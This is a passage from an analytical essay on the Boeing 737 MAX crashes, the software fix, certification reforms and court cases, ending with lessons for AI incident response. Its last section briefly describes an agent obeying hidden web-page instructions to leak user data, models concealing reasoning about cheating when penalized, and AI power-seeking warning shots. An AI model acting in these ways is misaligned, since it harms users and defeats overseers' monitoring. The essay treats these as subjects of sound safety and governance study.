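The comparison is rough because KNKT does not describe those crews or how wrong their readings were. Other crews might also have dealt with false MCAS activations without reporting them. Ten such cases would raise the chance to about 11 percent, although that many would be surprising in such a new fleet.

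### Would another crew have failed?

One can separate a crew's own failings from the situation they were in by asking whether another qualified crew with the same information would often have made the same mistake. The answer differs from one mistake to another.

| What went wrong | How other pilots did | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The Lion Air 610 pilots never recognized a runaway stabilizer. | The crew on 28 October needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, and had a third pilot's help. | Many crews would have been dangerously slow. |
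| The Lion Air first officer trimmed too little. | His captain had trimmed enough for more than five minutes, but the Ethiopian captain also stopped too early. | Partly the first officer's own weakness |
| The Lion Air captain handed over control without mentioning the trim. | Lion Air did not require its pilots to describe handling problems at a handover. | A lapse by the captain and a gap in the airline's rules |
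| Neither accident crew carried out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed. | The captain on 28 October also kept takeoff thrust at first. | Overload, or a weakness in training at more than one airline |
| The Ethiopian first officer could not turn the trim wheel. | Pilots in simulators could not turn it either. | The aircraft |

People usually cite the crew of 28 October to show that pilots could cope. But that crew took 55 times as long as the four seconds Boeing had assumed.

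This kind of confusion also occurs at established airlines in richer countries. The NTSB compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages did not help that crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes or find the right procedure.

The airmanship argument also weakens Boeing's position under the FAA's rules. When a system like MCAS fails, pilots must at first be able to counter it "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". If only unusually good pilots could have saved these aircraft, the design fell short of that rule. The pull on the Lion Air control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit for short periods. Boeing could reply that the rule covers the first moments of a failure, and that the force passed the limit only after the pilots had let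 the mistrim build up. That is a fair reading of the rule, but the reply again depends on the pilots trimming fully after every activation.

If many pilots fly by rote, as Langewiesche argues, Boeing had less reason to expect them to respond correctly within seconds to a failure nobody had told them about.

### Which change would protect every aircraft?

A second test is which change would protect the whole fleet at once. This test favors changing the software, even if the pilots played a large part in the crashes.

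Lion Air responded quickly and sensibly to the causes it could control, but its measures could protect only its own flights. On the day of the crash, it told its 737 pilots to review the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer. On 2 November it ordered more simulator training on both, which the FAA's directive never required. On 11 November its maintenance company ran the AOA installation test on all of Lion Air's MAX jets.

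Simulator practice for every MAX crew would have had a wider effect. It might have taught pilots to trim fully before using the cutout switches, the step that mattered most on the Ethiopian flight. But each flight would still have depended on two people responding correctly under pressure. A change to MCAS works on every aircraft that receives it, regardless of who is flying or what damaged the sensor.

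The new software took time, and Boeing did not have it ready before the second crash. Until it was ready, only a grounding could protect every aircraft, at great cost to Boeing and the airlines.

The best remedy does not have to address the largest or the first cause. If the NTSB is right that a bird broke the Ethiopian jet's vane, the crash would not have happened without the bird, but changing the software was still far more useful than anything anyone could do about birds.

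### Cause, blame and remedy

Much of the public argument mixed up cause, blame and remedy. A cause is something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. People are to blame when they failed to do something they could and should have done. The choice of remedy depends on who can act now and how many aircraft the change will reach. The Lion Air first officer's weak trimming was a cause of the crash, but he deserves much less blame than that might suggest. He took over during the emergency from a captain who did not mention the trim, and MCAS was not in the aircraft's manual.

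Indonesia's transport ministry assigned blame without first establishing the cause when it suspended Lion Air's technical director before searchers had recovered the flight data recorder. Boeing's statement of 27 November combined mostly accurate facts about maintenance and the crew with an assurance that the MAX was safe, so readers could easily conclude that the aircraft needed no change.

Bahrami made the same shift when he told the Senate that pilot action had played a significant role. This was true of the crash, but the FAA had needed to know whether the next crew would do better. Langewiesche's article shifts from cause to blame. Its subheading, which an editor may have written, begins with malfunctions that "caused two deadly crashes" and then calls an industry that fields unprepared pilots "just as guilty".

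The Ethiopian bureau made the opposite mistake by leaving out the crew's actions. Accident investigators are supposed to explain, not blame, so describing a pilot's mistake should not amount to an accusation. The omission spared the crew blame but left the explanation incomplete. The government owned the airline and ran the inquiry, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof of a motive. Lauber remarked that the lawyers suing over the crash "must be happy" with the report.

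### What the evidence settles

The Ethiopian bureau, the NTSB and the BEA all accept that MCAS contributed to the second crash, and KNKT found that it contributed to the first. Data from the flight recorders leave little doubt that both crews made mistakes that mattered, regardless of what the Ethiopian bureau published. Boeing's assumption about pilots proved wrong on all three flights, including the one that landed.

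Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design. More flight data would not settle which mattered more, because two necessary causes have no common scale for comparison.

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing could have tested how many well-trained crews would recover. It could have put a representative group of airline pilots in a simulator and given them a false AOA reading without warning. The FAA tested reaction times only after the grounding, when every 737 pilot had reason to know about MCAS and could no longer be surprised.

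## How the software was fixed and what the courts decided

In November 2018, FAA staff studied the Lion Air flight that had landed safely and concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures. Two years later, the agency let the MAX fly again only after Boeing had shown that safety no longer depended on how quickly a crew carried out a checklist when the stabilizer failed. The FAA (2020) describes both positions in its summary of the review.

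### What Boeing changed

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding and replaced the 2018 emergency order with a new directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). FAA engineers had sorted the faults behind the two crashes, and one they found later, into seven issues.

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One AOA sensor could set off MCAS. | The software compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and Speed Trim shut off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. |
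| Each use of the trim switch reset MCAS, which then trimmed nose-down again. | MCAS activates once per high-AOA event. The trim switch pauses it but no longer resets it. |
| Each command moved the stabilizer further, wherever it already stood. | MCAS stops at a position that still lets the pilots control the nose with the column alone. |
| Crews could not manage the moving stabilizer and the many alerts together. | Boeing wrote or revised eight checklists, and pilots train in a simulator. |
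| The AOA DISAGREE alert worked only with an optional gauge. | The alert works on every MAX. |
| A rare computer fault could move the stabilizer and require a quick response from the pilots. | The two flight control computers check each other and stop a wrong trim command. |
| Mechanics missed a miscalibrated sensor during repair and again at installation. | The sensor's maker added a final independent check to its repair manual, and airlines tested both sensors on each jet before it flew again. |

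Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the two vanes on opposite sides of the nose. The Lion Air sensors differed by 21 degrees and the Ethiopian ones by almost 60, so the comparison would have shut MCAS off on both flights. MCAS now also requires the angle-of-attack reading to rise from low to high after the flaps are up and while the pilots are flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high before the flaps came up, so this condition would probably have stopped MCAS too.

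A single MCAS activation can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about the same mistrim that the Ethiopian crew failed to correct by hand. But pilots can now correct it with the electric switches without triggering another full command, and the limit on the stabilizer's position lets them control the nose even if they don't trim. The FAA also had Boeing measure the force needed to turn the trim wheel, and accepted the results as compliant up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

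Some commenters on the draft directive, including families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, questioned whether the MAX should have MCAS at all, or wanted it to keep working after a failure. With only two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so MCAS has to shut off. The FAA answered that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. This is a good answer because losing MCAS is a minor problem, while a false activation was deadly. But a broken vane will still shake one pilot's column and make the airspeed readings disagree, and the crew has to cope with that.

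The simulator training requirement came from a separate FAA training report, not from the directive. The report was based on trials in September 2020 with airline pilots of varied experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union. Before flying the MAX, US airline pilots had to complete ground training and the simulator sessions that Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

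### Why six weeks became two years

The Boeing official who guessed "six weeks-ish" in Fort Worth was talking about a small change to MCAS. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he and some graduate students could rewrite MCAS in a couple of days, though the FAA would not accept the result. Levin reports in *Delays in Boeing Max return began with simulator near-crash* that Boeing had nearly finished its redesign by June 2019, but had to do much more after a simulator test that month.

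Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019) describes a test of such errors, in which three FAA pilots tried 33 scenarios, each with five bits flipped at once and chosen to do the most harm. In one scenario, the computer wrongly registered MCAS as active, so pulling on the column no longer stopped the trim, and the stabilizer moved nose-down. The pilots recovered using the runaway stabilizer checklist but thought it had taken too long. When they flew the scenario again and deliberately waited before responding, one of the three lost the aircraft. An FAA source said he was the one standing in for a typical US airline captain.

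Boeing had rated this fault "major" because it relied on the crew to intervene. After one crash in a simulator, the rating became "catastrophic", which meant Boeing had to remove the fault. However, a person familiar with the tests told Gates that the fault had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on the older 737, which has an identical computer.

The evidence from the FAA pilots was no stronger than Boeing's own simulator result from 2012. It was, if anything, weaker, because the pilots had delayed on purpose and the fault was far less likely than a damaged vane. But the FAA now wanted more proof before it would rely on a pilot.

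Boeing made both computers work at once and compare results, ending a practice dating from the 1980s of using one per flight. It could have protected the computer against only this fault, but Lemme, the former Boeing engineer who had written about the trim wheel, called the change "absolutely the right thing to do". He also told Levin that the change could turn ten test scenarios into 100. Engineers now had to consider whether a short circuit in one computer could disable the other, and what would happen if data reached one of them a fraction of a second late.

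The work was delayed further in November 2019, when American and European regulators sent back an incomplete audit of the software work. Boeing maintained that it had used the same format as in earlier submissions. The review also found trim wiring that did not meet separation rules, so airlines had to reroute it. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) puts the certification flights in the week of 29 June 2020 and the last failure tests in August. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October.

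The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the review and this time handled every MCAS-related approval itself. Most of the two years therefore went to work that had little to do with MCAS's original faults. Comparing two sensors and allowing only one activation were among the simpler parts of the job, so the length of the review does not excuse the delay in fixing MCAS before the second crash.

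### How the original approval had gone wrong

In 2019, 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators spent about five months reviewing how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. It published its findings that October in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The report's 12 main recommendations compile members' views because the FAA had not asked for consensus.

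The panel found that the FAA had followed its rules for modifying an existing design, and that those rules were part of the problem. They let a manufacturer apply older standards, some dating from 1967 in the MAX's case, to parts it had not changed, and did not require anyone to assess how all the changes worked together. Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, so an FAA engineer would have had to piece it together from separate documents.

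The FAA office overseeing Boeing had delegated a high share of the approvals to Boeing employees who acted for the agency, and the panel thought that a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the project. It criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself. It had also heard signs of "undue pressures" on those employees. Removing MCAS from the draft manual also kept the FAA's training board from understanding the system.

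Hart addressed his covering letter to Ali Bahrami, who had set up the panel and was still defending the reliance on pilots two months later. Hart wrote that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe, and that designers should remove hazards rather than rely mainly on pilots to deal with them. The panel's last recommendation, which concerns the months between the crashes, was that the FAA should review how it analyzes risk and issues interim directives after a fatal accident. The panel had looked at that period only in passing, so it offered this as a suggestion and did not conclude that the November 2018 directive was wrong.

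Congress addressed many of these points in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and describe the system in the manuals. Manufacturers must also report failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It also approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and can fine supervisors who interfere with them. The act also extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff and requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems.

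The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, which the 737 lacks. Two versions of the MAX were still uncertified by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required MAX jets, including those already in service, to have an additional, calculated source of AOA data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall or overspeed warning.

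### What Boeing admitted

On 7 January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021) names the target of the fraud as the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. Prosecutors agreed the same day to defer the case and drop it after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement's terms.

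Boeing admitted to quite narrow misconduct. In about November 2016, two of its technical pilots learned that MCAS could now operate at low speed. They concealed this from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, so the airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too. According to the agreement, the misconduct was neither widespread in the company nor facilitated by senior management. A senior Justice Department official, quoted in The Star's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021), said Boeing's employees had chosen "profit over candor".

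Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), about 70 percent of this, or $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA to defraud airlines buying the MAX. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours of deliberation. The verdict seems at odds with Boeing's admission but does not legally contradict it, because Forkner faced a different charge, the jury needed proof beyond reasonable doubt that he meant to defraud, and Boeing's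 agreement with prosecutors did not bind him.

### From a guilty plea to a dismissal

The families learned of the 2021 agreement only when it became public. They argued before Judge Reed O'Connor, who was overseeing the case in Texas, that prosecutors should have consulted them as victims of the crime. He agreed in October 2022 but ruled in early 2023 that he had no power to give them a remedy. He also wrote that Boeing's crime could properly be considered the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history".

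The agreement was two days from expiring when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to the role of diversity policy in choosing an independent monitor for Boeing and to how little say the court would have over the monitor.

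The department, by then under the Trump administration, dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025 and asked the court to dismiss the charge. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors said a trial might end in an acquittal. Forkner's case showed that juries could be skeptical, but Boeing had already admitted the facts, which should have made a conviction much easier. O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025. He did not think it served the public interest, but held that he could not block it for that reason.

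Thirty-one families appealed. At the hearing, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a*). On 31 March 2026, three judges of the Fifth Circuit unanimously ruled against the appeal. They rejected the claim that prosecutors had violated the families' rights (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

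Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, replied the same day in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. The complaint is reasonable for the 2021 agreement, since the families had objected during its three-year term without success.

No court convicted Boeing. The criminal charge concerned deception of the FAA about MCAS before the crashes. Prosecutors did not charge Boeing over its use of a single sensor, the hazard rating it gave MCAS, or its decision with the FAA to keep the fleet flying after the Lion Air crash, so the criminal case did not determine why the aircraft crashed. A separate SEC order dealt with the misleading statements of 2018 and 2019.

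To decide whether the 346 dead counted as crime victims, O'Connor had to determine whether the fraud had directly led to their deaths, and he found that it had. According to Cassell's summary of the reasoning, the FAA would have required training if it had received an honest account of MCAS, and trained pilots would have prevented both crashes. Boeing's defense of the MAX also depends on trained pilots being able to cope, but O'Connor's reasoning is more plausible because it assumes training on MCAS that the crews never had. Still, nobody tested it at a trial, and it doesn't rule out the other causes that KNKT listed.

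### The civil cases

In the civil courts, Boeing came closer to accepting responsibility for a crash. In November 2021 it admitted to the families suing over the Ethiopian flight that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition. It also admitted that this condition was a proximate cause of their losses, meaning a cause direct enough to make Boeing liable. In exchange, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Most of the cases settled, and the juries in the rest decide only how much Boeing owes.

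By mid-August 2026, an Illinois federal jury had awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. This was apparently the third Ethiopian Airlines case to reach a jury there, judging from Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*.

Investors have had less success in a suit accusing Boeing of hiding safety problems with the MAX. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*, the Fourth Circuit reversed a lower court's decision to let them sue as a group, because neither the investors nor the lower court had met the Supreme Court's standard for group suits. The ruling did not depend on whether Boeing had misled them.

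## What carries over to a first ambiguous AI incident

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that could prompt people to act on a larger danger. Lion Air 610 was a warning in this sense, and Boeing and the FAA responded to it within nine days. The second crash happened anyway. The argument that AI could go the same way runs roughly as follows:

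1. A first serious AI failure will probably have several contributing factors.
2. The developer will hold most of the evidence about them.
3. A user or operator will have done something wrong, so human error will be available as an explanation.
4. The system may therefore stay in use with its flaw.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. All three held for the MAX, yet Boeing and the FAA identified the software within days and decided to change it. They left the aircraft in service because they believed pilots would stop MCAS in the meantime. The argument also needs the premise that whoever decides whether to keep the system running thinks some safeguard, usually a person, is good enough until the repair is ready. A developer could leave its system running or take it offline, whether it blamed a user or accepted all the blame.

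The premise that several factors contribute to an incident is the easiest to defend. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. It sorts the causes of incidents into the system's design and training, the context it works in, and errors in how it understands, decides and acts. In one example, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could have filtered the agent's input better, and someone could have blocked the site. Either change might have prevented the harm, just as a better crew or a better MCAS might have saved Lion Air 610.

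Ezell and colleagues also admit that some causes fit more than one category. For example, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training is part of the system's design, but it also expresses the task someone set. The writer of an incident report therefore has some freedom in deciding where to assign fault.

### Five parts of the MAX case and their AI counterparts

Human error was easy to find on Lion Air 610, because the flight recorder showed the first officer trimming too briefly. In an AI incident, the equivalent might be a user who gave vague instructions, gave an agent more access than it needed or approved an action without reading it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that people tend to blame the operator even though investigations regularly find other factors. Dobbe attributes this to hindsight bias, which leads people to look for what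 the operator did wrong instead of asking what seemed sensible at the time.

The comparison is weaker where AI users have no professional standard to meet. Pilots hold licenses and practice emergencies, so Boeing could point to a checklist the crew should have known, while most chatbot users have never trained for a chatbot's failures. Some AI users also intend harm, which nobody aboard Lion Air 610 did. Someone who tricks a model into helping with a crime is both a cause of the harm and to blame for it. Blaming the user will therefore sometimes be correct, which makes that explanation harder to dismiss when it is only convenient.

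Boeing held the design documents, the simulator results and the emails, but KNKT had the flight recorder. An AI developer may hold the equivalent of all of these, including the flight recorder. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually leave out an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. They want developers to keep activity logs and give investigators access on request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information, and that developers who grant deeper access can influence what the assessors examine and publish.

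The AI record could be better evidence of intent than a flight recorder. KNKT had to infer what the Lion Air captain understood from his trim inputs and, months later, from cockpit sounds. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), an agent's intent often appears in its chain of thought before it takes any outward action. However, training can make this evidence unreliable, whereas the design of MCAS could not have made the flight recorder leave out a trim command. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behavior.

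As an interim remedy, Boeing and the FAA issued an instruction to pilots. An AI developer could similarly publish a warning, tighten its usage policy or require a person to approve risky actions. Dobbe cites the concern that such human oversight can become "rubber stamping", with frontline staff taking the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. He draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who holds that reducing operator error requires changing the environment the operator works in. Boeing eventually did this by limiting the stabilizer's movement so that pilots could control the nose with the column alone.

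AI developers can also instruct the system itself, which Boeing could not do with MCAS. They usually do this through a system prompt, text that the model receives with every conversation. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2024 change to the system prompt of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The change instructed Claude to tell users where its knowledge ends instead of calling news from after its training data unverified or a rumor. A change like this reaches every conversation on the developer's own service and doesn't depend on users reading a notice, so it is closer to a software update than to the FAA's directive. But it is less reliable than ordinary code, because a model may not always follow instructions.

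The FAA's risk estimate depended on 99 in 100 crews stopping MCAS. The same calculation applies to a person who reviews an AI agent's actions:

expected harms = actions × share that are harmful × share of harmful actions the reviewer misses

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, so reviewers face ten harmful actions a day. If they miss 1 in 100, one gets through every ten days, but if they miss 1 in 10, one gets through every day. As with the MAX, the result depends heavily on a human error rate that someone may simply have assumed.

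Dobbe doubts that probabilities are the best way to judge safety, and lists four things that anyone controlling a system needs: a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state and an accurate model of how it works. The Lion Air 610 crew had a goal and could act, but they had contradictory instruments and no knowledge of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew's manuals described the fault, but the crew lost much of their ability to act when the trim wheel would not turn. Someone supervising an AI agent could fail for similar reasons if the log is too long to read or the action is over before anyone can stop it. A company can't use this list to estimate how many failures to expect, but checking each item could have revealed the problem with the trim wheel, which the FAA's single percentage did not show.

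An AI company could test its reviewers more easily than Boeing could test pilots. It could plant known bad actions among the model's real ones and count how many the reviewers catch, without putting anyone in danger. But the model's failures may be less independent than those of AOA sensors. An attacker who finds a weakness in one copy of a model can exploit it in every other copy, whereas a bird strike breaks the vane on only one aircraft. A failure rate averaged over ordinary days would then understate the risk.

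After an AI incident, there may also be no risk estimate to criticize. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, as finding that AI lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. The FAA's estimate was poor, but its staff had written it down, so Congress could later challenge it.

After Lion Air, Boeing and the FAA reviewed whether the MAX had complied with the rules, but that review could not establish whether pilots would cope. An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking only whether it had run every test in its safety policy. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI developers, but they warn, based partly on the MAX, that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They cite internal surveys from the House inquiry in which 39 percent of the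 Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure and 29 percent feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can learn even less from an AI system's compliance with safety standards than they could from the MAX's. The FAA's rules had a long history, and Boeing could not rewrite them alone. AI developers, by contrast, largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, as Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, so a developer that passes its own test has shown only that it met a standard it chose.

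### How AI researchers have used the case

Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organizations behind three disasters: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the MAX crashes. Their title comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger. Deviance can become normal even when nobody is reckless. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually stop seeing it as a violation.

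The paper describes four mechanisms behind this drift. Production pressure discourages caution. People take past success as proof of safety. The division of labor keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. The paper uses the MAX mainly as an example of the last mechanism, and it is a good one, since Boeing's own employees approved much of the design on the FAA's behalf.

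The MAX is a weaker example of the normalization of deviance than Challenger. The engineers Vaughan studied had seen damaged seals on flight after flight and had come to accept them. Boeing's leaders approved the stronger MCAS at a single meeting, and the aircraft had been in service for only about 17 months when the first one crashed. Nobody had learned to ignore the problem through a long run of false activations. Boeing's main error was an assumption about pilots that it had never properly tested, and a company can make that mistake with its first product. An organization developing AI could likewise watch carefully for slipping standards and still miss an assumption that was wrong from the start.

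Barkett and colleagues also incorrectly write that the pilots on both flights were unable to override MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times, and the Ethiopian crew switched off its power. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a larger weakness in their argument, that the signs of drift they see at AI companies could equally be signs of organizations learning. They suggest that a company is probably learning if it revises its safety policy in response to new safety findings, but that its standards are probably slipping if the revisions follow competitors' moves.

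Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, treats MCAS as a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behavior match what people intend. She connects it with goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an objective in training and misapplies it in new situations. But MCAS did not learn its behavior, and Tallam herself calls it "a static rule-based system", which conflicts with her description of it as "AI-driven". Like Barkett and colleagues, she understates what pilots could do, writing that MCAS could activate repeatedly "without human override".

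Her broader point about human control has more merit. AI researchers call a system corrigible if people can correct it without resistance. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, so in that limited sense MCAS was less corrigible than the older 737 systems. This comparison does not depend on a theory of machine goals.

The same confusion about what counts as AI appears in *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes*, an entry in an AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The entry calls MCAS an AI system because it makes automated decisions from sensor data, but by that definition a thermostat is also an AI system. Counts of AI incidents should exclude the MAX, even if the case is useful for thinking about such incidents.

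Dobbe avoids this problem because he is interested in software-based automation in general. In his summary of his 2022 paper, he uses the MAX as the main example and attributes the crashes largely to management and governance. He lists five factors from the House inquiry: competition with Airbus, faulty assumptions about technology and pilots, concealment, conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. He concludes that nobody can make an AI model safe by looking at the model alone.

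This is the most useful of the three readings because it applies to what happened between the crashes. By December 2018 the technical fault was understood, and the remaining decisions were about who would carry the risk and for how long. Dobbe is less reliable on the accidents. He attributes the dives to a problem with a "calibration algorithm", but the algorithm worked as Boeing had designed it, and it was the Lion Air sensor that someone had miscalibrated.

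*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies. In its example of commercial drones, the paper suggests a new government overseer instead of the FAA, partly because of the FAA's record on the MAX. But a new agency would also need technical knowledge, and at first the companies would have most of it.

### Would a first incident prompt action?

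People often predict that a limited AI disaster would be a "Chernobyl moment" that leads countries to cooperate and developers to put safety ahead of speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano for this prediction but argues against it, using a model of two developers racing to build very powerful AI.

In simplified form, each developer compares the value of leading with the value of following:

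value of leading = prize − expected cost of a disaster

value of following = what is left for the loser − expected cost of a disaster

In the model, a disaster would harm both developers regardless of who caused it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares winning the race with losing it. The loser gets almost nothing, so each still wants to be first. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse doesn't change that, and it may even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The paper concludes that a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to bring in outside measures, such as liability rules, that change the payoffs.

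The model fits a worldwide catastrophe better than a first, limited incident. Most of the commercial cost of the MAX crashes fell on Boeing and its customers, not on Airbus. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to avoid a second crash, but it didn't ground the fleet after the first. An AI company whose product harms someone would probably also bear much of the cost. The MAX case suggests that this may not be enough to make the company withdraw the product if it believes a repeat is unlikely.

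*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives more reason for hope in some respects. If an AI system made an early, small-scale attempt to gain power in ways its designers never intended, the attempt would be tangible evidence of the danger. The earlier it came, the more time researchers would have to respond, though the added attention might not produce a solution if the problem is hard. According to the paper, such warning shots are also likely to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems have become safer. By contrast, MCAS never became harder to catch, and its second failure looked much like its first.

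*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, leaves open how a warning shot leads to useful change and calls for historical case studies. It also notes that people interpret evidence of AI risk differently. The MAX is a good case study because it shows that a warning can prompt some kinds of action without others. Boeing and the FAA noticed the problem, diagnosed it and started on a permanent fix within about a month, but they failed to protect passengers until the fix was ready. Even if someone correctly predicts that a first AI incident will lead to investigations, official warnings and a promised repair, the same failure could still happen again.

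### What was different about the MAX

MCAS was ordinary computer code, and it did what its designers had specified. It is a clear example of Leveson's observation, quoted by Dobbe, that serious software accidents nearly always come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Engineers could read the rules and work out what the stabilizer would do if the angle of attack reading was false. Once the FAA knew the flaw, it could also check the repair, because the same readings always produce the same result.

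A language model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) borrows from aerospace the idea of tracing each part of a design back to a requirement, but notes that it is often hard even to say what a model's weights mean. According to Dobbe's summary of the International AI Safety Report, developers don't fully understand how their models work. An investigator could therefore obtain every file the company has and still be unable to explain what the model did.

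The argument about ambiguity is stronger for AI than for the MAX. Dickson's claim that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash was a poor excuse, but an AI developer could truthfully say the same about an incident of its own. The developer would also find it harder than Boeing did to prove it had fixed the problem, since a retrained model can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested.

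An AI developer can remove a fault without understanding it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can often switch back to an earlier version. Boeing had no certified earlier version of MCAS, and new flight-control software had to pass the FAA before any airline could use it. Switching back a model should therefore be much quicker and cheaper than grounding a fleet of aircraft. Switching back won't work for models whose weights are public, because anyone may have a copy, and it does little good if the earlier version has the same flaw.

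Aviation also had institutions that AI mostly lacks, such as independent investigators and regulators who could ground an aircraft. Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic by comparison and want an AI equivalent of the NTSB that publishes its findings in full. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency extensive access to an AI system after an incident.

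That proposal would require a developer to write out its argument that an advanced system does not threaten national security before releasing it. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument, regardless of who was at fault. Under a similar rule for aircraft safety, the first Lion Air flight would have been enough to require a report, because its crew reacted far more slowly than Boeing had assumed. The FAA could have reconsidered the aircraft on those grounds while people were still arguing about the mechanics and the pilots.

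Only some of aviation's institutions failed after the first MAX crash, so the case does not show that AI must do worse. The flight recorders worked, the investigators did their job, and within weeks anyone could compare the two Lion Air flights. The FAA failed by letting the MAX keep flying when it already had the power to ground it. Giving an AI regulator similar power would be useful, but the MAX case shows that someone must also set out in advance what evidence would lead the regulator to use it. A regulator's approval can also reassure people too much. Many airlines kept flying the MAX partly because the FAA still considered it airworthy. AI customers have less reassurance of that kind.

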